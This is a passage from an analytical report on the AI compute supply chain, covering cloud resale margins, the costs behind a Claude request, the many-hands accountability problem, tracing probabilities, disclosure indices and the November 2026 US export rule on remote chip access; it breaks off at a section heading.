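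One explanation is that the clouds take a share of Anthropic's profit on each sale rather than a fixed share of the price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that the clouds receive about half of the gross margin. At that share, a fee of 16 cents on the dollar implies a 32% gross margin on these sales, and 35 cents implies 70%. Anthropic's overall gross margin did rise, from 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

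A developer that gives away half its profit still earns most by charging the price that maximizes total profit, which is 6 in Spengler's example. A developer that gives away 20% of its revenue but pays all the costs would charge 6.25. Both prices are well below the 8 that two separate monopolists would charge. The clouds' large fee may therefore reduce Anthropic's income without making Claude much more expensive for users.

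When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on its own cloud, it paid for the machines and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it would stop paying this share. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). If a bank spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI now gets nothing directly from the sale. It used to get $20.

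In Spengler's example, ending a 20% revenue share would lower the seller's most profitable price by 4%, from 6.25 to 6. Microsoft and OpenAI didn't promise any price cut. Competition may help customers more, since OpenAI can now sell through Amazon and other clouds. It has good reason to do so because it earns nothing from extra sales on Microsoft's cloud.

OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* puts that share at 20%. Microsoft therefore earns money even from ChatGPT subscriptions it doesn't sell.

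Comparing developers' revenues is risky because developers account for cloud sales differently. When a cloud sells $100 of Claude, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the cloud's fee as an expense. OpenAI counted only its $20 share of a $100 sale.

### From a chip to a request

Some of these figures give a rough breakdown of one purchase. Suppose a customer buys $100 of OpenRouter credit and spends it all on Claude, and OpenRouter sends the requests to a cloud company's model platform. The customer pays $105.50, including OpenRouter's $5.50 fee.

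| Part of the price | Approximate amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Router's fee | $5.50 | OpenRouter's published rate |
| Model platform's fee | $35 | Estimate from Anthropic's filing, first half of 2026 |
| Anthropic's research, staff, other costs and profit | $50 | What remains after the other parts |
| Running the machines, including overheads | $5.50 | Estimate using McKinsey's neocloud figures |
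| Machine owner's profit, before interest | $1 | Estimate using McKinsey's neocloud figures |
| NVIDIA's gross profit | $6 at most | Estimate; assumes that NVIDIA receives the machine's whole price |
| Making the machine | $2 at least | The rest of the machine's price |

The last four rows come from Anthropic's cost of serving customers, which Tom's Hardware gives as $2.38 billion on revenue of $16.29 billion, or about $15 for every $100. The table assumes that requests through a cloud cost the same to serve as other requests, and that the machine's owner divides its income in the same proportions as McKinsey's neocloud. The total is 50 cents short because of rounding.

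Building rent and electricity probably account for about $2 of the $5.50 in running costs. In one Texas lease that measuredai describes, the landlord charges the equivalent of about $90 a month for each kilowatt of computing equipment, and electricity costs about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system, which is similar to the B200, needs about 2.1 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. If cooling adds 40% to the electricity, the building and power cost about 40 cents an hour per chip, or 12% of the average rent McKinsey expected for a B200 over five years.

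Several of these payments can go to the same company. When Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and sells it through Amazon's platform, Amazon gets the platform fee and the rent, and replaces NVIDIA as the chip designer. It could receive about half of the $100 before paying its own costs. A customer who bought directly from Anthropic at the same price would save only the router's fee, and Anthropic would keep the $35 platform fee.

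Training the model costs much more than answering the request. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for research, training and internal use in the same half-year, or about $36 for every $100 of revenue. That $36 comes out of Anthropic's $50.

Chip prices therefore have a small direct effect on the price of a request. If the machine cost 10% more, serving these requests would cost about 80 cents more. The user's price would rise by more than that only if the companies further down applied percentage markups to the increase, as in the first calculation above.

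### How another company can lower the price

A specialist may be able to build or borrow more cheaply than its customer. Many landlords of AI data centres are former Bitcoin miners that already had land and a large electricity connection. Lenders are reluctant to finance a building that depends on rent from a young neocloud, so financially stronger companies guarantee the rent. NVIDIA guaranteed up to $860.3 million of the neocloud Nscale's rent at the Texas site, according to measuredai. The landlord could then borrow against NVIDIA's credit instead of Nscale's.

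The savings on interest can be large. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion at about 5.9%, backed by a contract with Meta. By November, some of its bonds were trading at yields above 16%, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave raises forecast after 168% revenue growth* (2026). A year's interest on $50,000 of equipment comes to about 34 cents an hour at 5.9% and 91 cents at 16%. Interest rates rose generally between those dates, so Meta's contract explains only part of the gap, but even half that saving could pay for another company's markup.

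A reseller can also keep machines busier. If a machine costs its owner $2 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, each useful hour costs $4 when the machine is busy half the time. A reseller that combines many customers' work might keep it busy 80% of the time, which reduces the cost to $2.50 per useful hour. It could then add a 20% markup and charge $3, still a dollar less than the first owner's cost.

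A reseller that gets a 30% bulk discount by committing to a large amount of capacity for several years can add a 15% markup and still charge small customers about 20% less than the normal price. In return for the discount, it risks having to pay for capacity it can't sell.

A reseller can cut its price by supplying something worse than it advertises, such as a weaker model, or by getting access through stolen or prohibited accounts.

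### When a buyer can tell why a price is low

Buyers of machine time can check their purchase most easily, because they can run their own software on the rented machine and measure its speed. If it performs as advertised, most of them don't need to know whether the low rent comes from cheap finance or from keeping the machines busy. But a speed test won't show whether the chips were smuggled or whether the neocloud can pay its debts until the contract ends. The risk of default matters more to a customer that has paid in advance, and CoreWeave alone expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months.

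A buyer of model access can compare the model's answers with a trusted reference, as Gao and colleagues did, and can compare the price with the reseller's likely costs.

A very large discount is hard to explain by legitimate means. If a reseller took 90% off $100 of Claude requests at the official price, it would charge $10 for requests that cost Anthropic about $15 to serve. Anthropic itself would lose money at that price, so it is unlikely to have given the reseller a bulk discount that large.

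A discount of 20% is more ambiguous. A cloud company that keeps 35 cents of every dollar could give a large customer 20 cents and still make a profit, but a dishonest reseller could offer the same discount by substituting a cheaper model. The buyer learns more by asking the developer whether the seller is authorised and, if it is, asking the seller for the terms of its discount. An unauthorised reseller that hides its supplier can't pass either check, even if it charges the full price.

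## Whether longer chains hide who is in control

An unauthorised reseller can hide its supplier, and an honest cloud company may not know who its customers' customers are. A natural explanation is that the chain has become too long for anyone to follow. That explanation combines three separate claims:

- Depth makes the end user harder to identify.
- Depth makes it harder to find a company that could intervene, for instance by closing an account or cutting off the power.
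- Depth makes it harder to assign blame when something goes wrong.

One of these can be true when another is false. For instance, the Defense Department's use of Claude was public knowledge, but the department and Anthropic still disagreed about who should set limits on that use. In the Megaspeed case, the US government found seven companies to blacklist even though nobody had publicly identified the end users.

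### The argument from many hands

The argument that longer chains hide who is in control began as an argument about blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to it. One was "many hands", meaning that when many people contribute to a harmful outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same four barriers to machine learning.

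The problem of many hands can arise within a single company, since even one program can involve many programmers, testers and managers. A victim can then hold the company responsible without finding out which engineer made the mistake. The victim can't do this when those people work for several companies.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extended the argument to such cases. It runs roughly as follows:

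1. A company that builds an AI product connects services that other companies run, and each of those companies keeps control of its own service.
2. The product's behaviour depends on all of them, so usually no single company controls the whole.
3. Each company knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon".
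4. To assess a risk, somebody has to know both how a system was made and what people use it for. Often no company knows both.
5. A regulator may therefore demand explanations from a company that can't give them.

The chain can also change from one use to the next. In one example, software that detects a face in a video sends the image to a separate service that identifies the person, which may then trigger a third system that raises an alert. It may be clear only afterwards which companies took part. A router that chooses a host for each request has much the same effect.

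Cobbe and colleagues also show how the law can put responsibility in the wrong place. European data protection law gives most duties to the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer to the "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. A small company that buys an AI service will probably count as the controller, even though the provider runs the model and sets non-negotiable contract terms, which often describe the provider as a processor. The EU's highest court looks at the facts rather than the contract, but only after someone sues or investigates.

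The same court has ruled that people have a right to know who received their personal data. But a controller that doesn't know can tell them only what kinds of company received it.

Later writers have mostly accepted this argument and added to it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from how several companies' technologies interact, in which case no company created it alone. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) summarises interviews by Widder and Nafus, which found that engineers who build one component may take responsibility for it and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

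*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems fair, but it requires information that a long chain may hide. Another option is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if nobody proves that it was at fault. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, the many-hands problem has already led to arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems. Strict liability would give the victim somebody to sue, though perhaps not the company that could have prevented the harm, and it would do little about a smuggler's shell company that has already closed.

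Hopkins and colleagues object to treating dispersed responsibility as inevitable, because people design supply chains and can design them to make failures easier to correct.

The argument from many hands gives good reason to expect blame to be hard to assign, but weaker reason to think that no one can intervene. Cobbe and colleagues themselves stress that a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supply services at several points in many chains, and one of their diagrams shows a single provider in three places. A chain like that may have many participants and still have one obvious company to ask to intervene.

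The accountability horizon suggests that end users become harder to identify as the chain gets longer. But Cobbe and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, and don't measure how much knowledge is lost with each added company.

### Tracing a chain and discovering it

A simple calculation shows why depth might matter. Suppose a chip changes hands five times between the chip maker and the end user. An investigator who starts with the chip maker needs a record of every hand-over. If somebody records and shares each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of tracing the whole chain is:

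0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

So even good record-keeping fails about four times in ten.

A journalist doesn't have to start at the beginning. The chain includes five companies after the chip maker, counting the end user. Suppose each has an independent 0.3 chance of leaving a public trace, such as a customs record, a loan filing or a job advertisement. The chance that at least one trace exists is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

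With only one company, it would be 0.3. A longer chain can therefore be harder to trace in full but easier to discover.

Discovering a chain isn't the same as identifying its end user. The trace might come from a distributor, and the chance that the end user leaves one itself is still 0.3, however many companies come before it. But a trace lets the investigator start partway along. If *f*(*n*) is the chance of identifying the end user after *n* hand-overs, then:

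*f*(*n*) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × *f*(*n* − 1), with *f*(0) = 1

The investigator can identify the end user from a trace it leaves or, if there is none, by identifying the company before it in the chain and getting the record of the last hand-over. The chip maker is known from the start, so *f*(0) is 1.

| Hand-overs | Chance of a complete set of records | Chance of at least one public trace | Chance of identifying the end user with both |
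|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| 3 | 73% | 66% | 86% |
| 5 | 59% | 83% | 83% |
| 10 | 35% | 97% | 81% |

Longer chains only modestly reduce the chance of success for an investigator who can use both records and traces. The chance falls by 12 percentage points between one hand-over and ten, and barely falls further after that. The probabilities in the table are invented, so it shows only that the two effects can largely cancel out.

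### When the companies are not independent

Both calculations assume that each company's behaviour tells us nothing about the others'. Real chains often break this assumption.

If one person secretly runs all five companies and makes a single decision about what to record and reveal, the chance of a complete set of records rises from 0.59 to 0.9, because only one decision can go wrong. The chance of a public trace falls from 0.83 to 0.3. Adding more companies under the same owner changes neither figure.

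A lawsuit, bankruptcy or stock-market listing can also expose several companies at once, because it may produce documents about everyone the company involved dealt with.

The length of a chain has little effect on whether it can be traced when somebody breaks it on purpose. If four hand-overs each have a 0.99 chance of leaving a usable record and a smuggler's has only 0.1, the chance of tracing the whole chain is about 0.096. Removing the four honest hand-overs would raise it only to 0.1. A reseller that mixes its customers' requests across pooled accounts can make a chain similarly hard to trace, even if it is the only intermediary.

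Finally, a trace is useful only if somebody recognises it. Alibaba's subsidiary took its pledge over Megaspeed's Malaysian equipment in June 2024, more than two years before The Straits Times described it.

### A map made from public documents

Cen and colleagues have tried to reconstruct the AI industry's relationships from public sources. They started with 36 organisations, mostly developers of large models, and searched Google for each one's deals and partnerships in every month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other pages. After they merged duplicates and dropped rarely mentioned names, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

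The links include supply, partnership, investment and regulation. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed every detail of 45, found one with the wrong status, and couldn't check the other four, in some cases because the page no longer existed.

The map shows that public documents can reveal parts of a chain well beyond the first customer. For example, they show that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence.

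Much of this evidence is thin, though, because about 80% of the links appear in only one document, 12% in two, and 8% in three or more. Links are counted separately each month, so a partnership mentioned in one article in May and another in June counts as two links with one document each. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much of the map depends on a single source. At the other extreme, 35 documents covered the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2026 alone.

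Extra coverage doesn't always settle the facts. In February 2026, some articles put NVIDIA's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion.

The map omits private deals, paywalled pages and most non-English documents. The searches began with model developers, so the map probably covers developers much better than it covers landlords, distributors and small resellers.

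The researchers' filter makes this gap worse. It excluded names with fewer than three extracted records, which removed more than half of the roughly 9,700 names. A shell company, if it appeared at all, might well have only one link in one article. The software reads each document twice, so such a company would normally produce two records and be excluded from the analysis, though it would remain in the published dataset.

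The map can't show whether longer chains hide who is in control. A path through it may not be a real chain. If NVIDIA sells chips to a cloud company, and the cloud company sells data storage to a bank, the bank may never use an NVIDIA chip. The map also can't show how many links are missing, so nobody can use it to compare how much of long and short chains is visible. For that, researchers would first need chains they already knew in full, perhaps from court records, and could then test how much of each one an outsider would have found.

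The map says more about where to look for a company that might intervene. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration:

*HHI* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here each *s* is one company's share of all the relationships. The result is 0.020, the same as for 51 equally connected companies. The 740 companies in computing and hardware are as concentrated as about 18 equally connected ones. These figures count reported relationships rather than money, and the choice of 36 starting points probably overstates the concentration. But they fit Cobbe's point that the same few companies appear in many chains.

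A well-connected company can't necessarily stop a particular user. NVIDIA has 1,163 links on the map, second only to Google, but it can't switch off a chip it has sold. A landlord with one tenant might not appear on the map at all and still be able to cut off that tenant's power in minutes. Doing so would also cut off every innocent customer in the building. In a long chain, it may be easier to find someone who can stop everything than someone who can stop only the right user.

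### Do developers that own their machines disclose more?

If short chains made companies easier to see, developers that own their machines should disclose more than developers that rent them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough test. It scored 13 AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, including nine about the computing behind their main model. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

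Amazon and Google, which own huge numbers of chips, each earned one of the index's nine points for computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rented theirs, earned none. The index itself doesn't sort developers into owners and renters.

Even that small gap is misleading, because Amazon and Google could each earn their one point by naming themselves as their computing provider. Nine of the 13 developers named their provider, and only nine scored anything on computing, so the two companies' points must have been for naming it. All four scored zero on the other eight questions, which cover topics such as the number of chips, the energy they used and how the company divided them among its teams.

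Overall scores don't follow chip ownership either. Among the six developers that have appeared in every edition since 2023, AI21 Labs and Anthropic scored highest in 2025, while OpenAI and Meta scored lowest. Anthropic and OpenAI both rented most of their chips, and Meta owned its chips.

Only IBM, which has its own cloud business, and Writer, a much smaller company without one, got full marks on computing. xAI, whose group owns most of its machines, tied for the lowest overall score, at 14.

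Thirteen companies are too few to rule out a modest effect. The index also measures what developers tell the public about models from around May 2025, not what a regulator could find out. Still, if owning the machines made a big difference to disclosure, that difference should have been visible here.

The index does contain one piece of evidence that intermediaries hide end users. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers, both disclose that they lack information about how intensively the businesses that deploy their models use them, and for what. The index lets a developer earn a point for admitting that it lacks some information and naming the party that has it, so a high score can mean that a developer is open about what it doesn't know.

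### Other causes of opacity

Some companies choose to keep secrets. IBM earned every point on the index's 34 questions about the resources behind a model, such as data and computing, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that company choice is a core reason for the variation, since market conditions don't prevent a company from disclosing a great deal. They also see reasons for secrecy unrelated to depth. Developers facing copyright lawsuits may not want to describe their training data, and companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage.

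Companies have also become less willing to take part in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft and NVIDIA were among those that declined. Supply chains can't have changed enough in a year to explain this decline. Meta's score also halved, although part of the drop may reflect new and stricter questions.

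Confidentiality agreements are another possible cause. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that companies fail to pass on what they know about risks "most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality", but this is an inference. The index gives some reason to doubt that contracts explain everything. Wan and colleagues generally award the point even if a contract forbids a disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the restriction. A developer with a zero has therefore usually not said that a contract restricts it, though some contracts may forbid saying so.

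Longer chains can also hide who is in control because each additional company brings another contract, which may require confidentiality. But the terms of the contracts matter more than their number. Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry each put one company between Anthropic and the customer, but Anthropic handles the customer's text only on Foundry. Anthropic could also see less about Bedrock customers after Amazon stopped sharing their text, even though the chain stayed the same length.

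National borders have a similar effect. Cobbe and colleagues describe "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies move part of their work to countries with weaker laws. Their examples include preparing training data where privacy and labour protections are weaker, and putting computers where water and energy are cheap. Some laws apply to conduct abroad, but they are difficult to enforce. An investigator may need a foreign government's help to get a company's records. Longer chains are more likely to cross a border, but a single foreign reseller is enough to stop an inquiry this way.

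Hidden ownership can make a chain look longer than it is. Depth is the number of independent organisations in a chain, so five companies with one secret owner add only one to it. Someone counting names on a register would see five and might blame the chain's length for hiding who is in control, when the actual cause is that the register doesn't show who gives the orders. This is roughly the difficulty with Megaspeed's little-known Singapore owner, and removing the other companies from that chain would not solve it.

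### When one company does everything

A single integrated company may be the hardest for outsiders to see into. When Google runs Gemini on its own chips in its own data centre, no cloud company sends it an invoice, no lender needs to register a claim on the machines, and no landlord has to announce a new tenant. An arrangement inside one company would not have produced a pledge like the one that helped reporters link Alibaba to Megaspeed.

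Epoch AI's estimates of computing use offer some support for this. They are much rougher for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, which rely on their parent companies' chips, than for OpenAI, which rents chips. But SpaceXAI mostly uses its own group's machines, and its estimate has the narrowest uncertainty interval of all. Integration seems to obscure computing use most when a company has many other uses for the same chips.

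A regulator with the power to demand records has to make only one demand of an integrated company, and the company can't reply that somebody else holds the answer. It is also clear who could close the user's account and who should take the blame if nobody did. If the same business were split among five companies, journalists might find more to read, but the regulator would have to send five demands, perhaps to five countries.

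## Rules that require sellers to know their customers' customers

A government can make sellers question their customers rather than question every company in a chain itself. A look-through rule is a legal duty to find out about parties beyond one's direct customer or supplier. The United States has had such a rule for rented AI chips since 19 November 2026. The European Union requires companies to pass on information about banks' technology suppliers and about the models inside AI products.

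### Why rules on shipping chips left renting open

An export licence covers the movement of goods, software or technology. When a company in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules didn't cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

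The advice mattered much more once the US had stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those restrictions by requiring sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company could no longer have the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore, but the rule didn't mention renting chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips (National Law Review, 2026), and data centres in the region rented computing power to Chinese customers.

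In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers that trained large AI models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order that called for the reporting requirement.

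The Biden administration also issued a broader rule in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and would have controlled the weights of some proprietary models. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

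BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers was a "red flag" for weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A red flag obliges the seller to investigate further, but it doesn't make renting computing power to those customers illegal.

BIS then regulated remote access to some chips inside China before settling the question for chips elsewhere. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed certain chip sales to China if, among other conditions, the buyer screened out unauthorised remote users. In May, BIS confirmed that the 2023 headquarters test still applied to Chinese companies' offices abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore office therefore couldn't receive an advanced chip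 without a licence, but it could apparently rent the same chip from a local data centre.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule in mid-November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where older rules used "AI", because a recent executive order changed the term.

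The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence for advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies, directly or indirectly, more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

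In practice, a seller has to:

1. Ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them.
2. Find out whether restricted companies will get more than the permitted amount.
3. Resolve any doubts, or apply for a licence, which BIS considers case by case.
4. If it ships without a licence, tell the recipient in writing that a later change in use may need one.
5. Keep records of the data centre's checks to show BIS.

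Separately, sellers now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt, but the seller must report the shipments to BIS every month.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The limit is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), summed over all the chips that restricted companies can use. For one chip:

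TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations a second × bits in each number

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay just below the limit and 758 exceed it. National Law Review worked out the number for other hardware too:

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
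|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack, with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack, with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small amount of computing by the industry's standards. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

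The limit restricts how much computing power a company can use at once, but not how long the company can use it. A company that rented 757 H100s would need about 13 months to do the work that 10,000 do in 30 days. It could still train a fairly large model if it was willing to wait, though it would probably fall behind competitors.

Lawyers seem to disagree about whether to add unrelated customers' chips together when applying the limit, which matters a great deal to a cloud company with many small Chinese customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre. They have about 15.8 million TPP in total, which is over the limit, but only 1.6 million each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on the total that restricted companies receive. Katten advises data centres to compare each customer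 group's computing power with the limit, which would leave all ten start-ups below it.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one customer's chips among its own connected sites, because the rule adds up computing across "linked data centres". These sites work as one, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data among themselves, and the link can be purely digital. A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Heim and colleagues thought that a very large training run would be difficult to split up, but the operators would have to compare customer lists to notice if a customer did this.

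### Looking past the first customer

Suppose a server builder sells to a cloud company in Johor. The cloud company rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which supplies them to a developer in Beijing. The developer now has access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule applies even though the developer has no contract with the cloud company, because it covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

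The rule also covers some cases in which a restricted company never uses the chips itself. In the rule's preamble, BIS included customers outside the restricted countries that train models for a restricted company, take part in such training or provide models to it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Singapore company that trained a model on rented chips and gave its weights to a restricted company in Shanghai would seem to be covered. It is less clear whether selling answers from the model would count as "providing" it. If it does, the rule could cover selling access to models as well as renting out chips.

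Whether a seller needs a licence depends on where the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the data centre's checks must also cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in the restricted countries. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A question about control might have prompted a closer look at Megaspeed, which had separated from a Chinese parent and had an obscure Singapore owner, although asking wouldn't have revealed who was behind that owner.

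National Law Review describes the seller's investigation as "two layers deep". In the Johor example, the server builder checks the cloud company and its customers. One of those customers is the reseller, which may be entirely Singaporean-owned. The server builder would find the Beijing developer only if the cloud company also asks the reseller whom it supplies and the reseller tells the truth. The rule therefore covers more layers than the seller's ordinary checks are likely to reveal.

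Katten advises closing this gap by contract. A data centre operator can forbid resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit the reseller and end the agreement. It can also ask what each customer will use the chips for, including whether it will train models. These clauses give the operator a reason to investigate and a way to act on what it finds, but they don't guarantee that the reseller will be honest.

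### Silence and false answers

A seller breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. If a data centre won't or can't give enough information, the new rule presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

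This presumption gives sellers a reason to find out who their customers' customers are, because they can lose a sale if they don't know. Previously, they could treat their ignorance as a defence. Data centres also have a reason to collect this information, because they may be unable to buy chips without it.

False answers are harder to deal with. If a cloud company forges a convincing customer list, the seller has collected the information the rule requires and may have no reason to doubt it. The cloud company could face penalties for the lie and for the unlicensed use, but the seller would probably avoid them. A dishonest customer therefore does better by lying than by refusing to answer. Sellers can make lying harder by comparing the customer list with invoices or interviewing the end users, as NVIDIA did in Asia.

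A data centre's owner or operator has its own duty if the use of the chips changes after the sale. Suppose a cloud company in Jakarta installs 2,000 H100s for Indonesian customers, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Whoever makes the transfer, usually the owner or operator, must get the licence, even if that company had no part in importing the chips. This gives US regulators legal authority over chips that already have a foreign owner, though they may have trouble enforcing it against a company with no business in the US.

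Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, although it probably meant the 12 million limit, and did not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

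### The exception for recommendation systems

The new restriction doesn't apply to computing that a data centre supplies only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. Online shops and social media companies use these systems heavily, and BIS sees less danger in them than in general-purpose models. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. To use the exception, the seller must report details such as the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it made.

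This exception works only if someone knows what the chips are being used for. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud operator can't normally tell which model a customer runs. A customer could describe its work as product recommendations and run a text generator on the same machines at night. The operator would have to inspect the work, require technical proof or rely on the customer's promise.

The text may also contradict itself. Katten points out that BIS told operators that serve recommender systems, in the preamble, that they could continue for 90 days but would then need a licence. That requirement would remove much of the exception's value, so Katten advises companies to check with BIS before relying on it.

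### The 50% test and the dispute over the past

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule in the preamble. It said that exporting a chip "for an entity" had always included exports to a data centre where a restricted company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or remotely used more than 50% of the computing power. It added that companies that had read the rule more narrowly should report themselves.

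This test and the new threshold can give opposite results. If a data centre rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to one Chinese company, that company has 60% of the capacity but only 9.5 million TPP, so only the old rule, as BIS now reads it, covers it. If the data centre instead has 10,000 H100s and rents the company 2,000, the company has 20% of the capacity but 31.7 million TPP, so only the new restriction covers it.

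The description quoted by Holland & Knight also refers to a single entity as the main user, so two unrelated Chinese companies with 40% each might both pass the test. NVIDIA's earlier 51% condition would have counted their shares together.

BIS has a reasonable textual argument. "For an entity" can mean more than "to an entity", and someone who fills a Malaysian building with chips for one Chinese tenant has arguably exported them for that tenant. This reading need not conflict with the advice of 2009 and 2014, which concerned the service of supplying computing power, while the 2023 rule concerns the earlier shipment of the chips.

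The opposing arguments seem stronger, at least about what companies could have known. BIS had told them for over a decade that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules. It had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past data-centre deals "significant but contestable". No court has settled the matter.

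A cloud company that built a data centre around one Chinese customer in 2024 may get a lighter penalty if it reports itself to BIS, but it would also be giving BIS evidence for a violation the company may not have committed. Katten recommends getting legal advice before making a disclosure.

### Chips inside the United States

The new restriction covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so its text doesn't cover chips that stay in US data centres. Kasanmascheff, in *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*, gives the example of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which rented NVIDIA chips from the American company Oracle through the US cloud.

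A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Johor without someone getting a licence could still rent them in Texas, unless another law applied. This is odd if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models. But American authorities can more easily inspect a data centre in Texas, demand its records and order it to close an account, though they would still need to know which customer to look for. The 2024 identity-check proposal would have helped them identify that customer, because it covered American cloud companies and their foreign customers.

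The restriction on remote access applies to American companies' data centres abroad. A US cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without the new country licence, but it can't use that exemption to rent 1,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing.

### The first weeks

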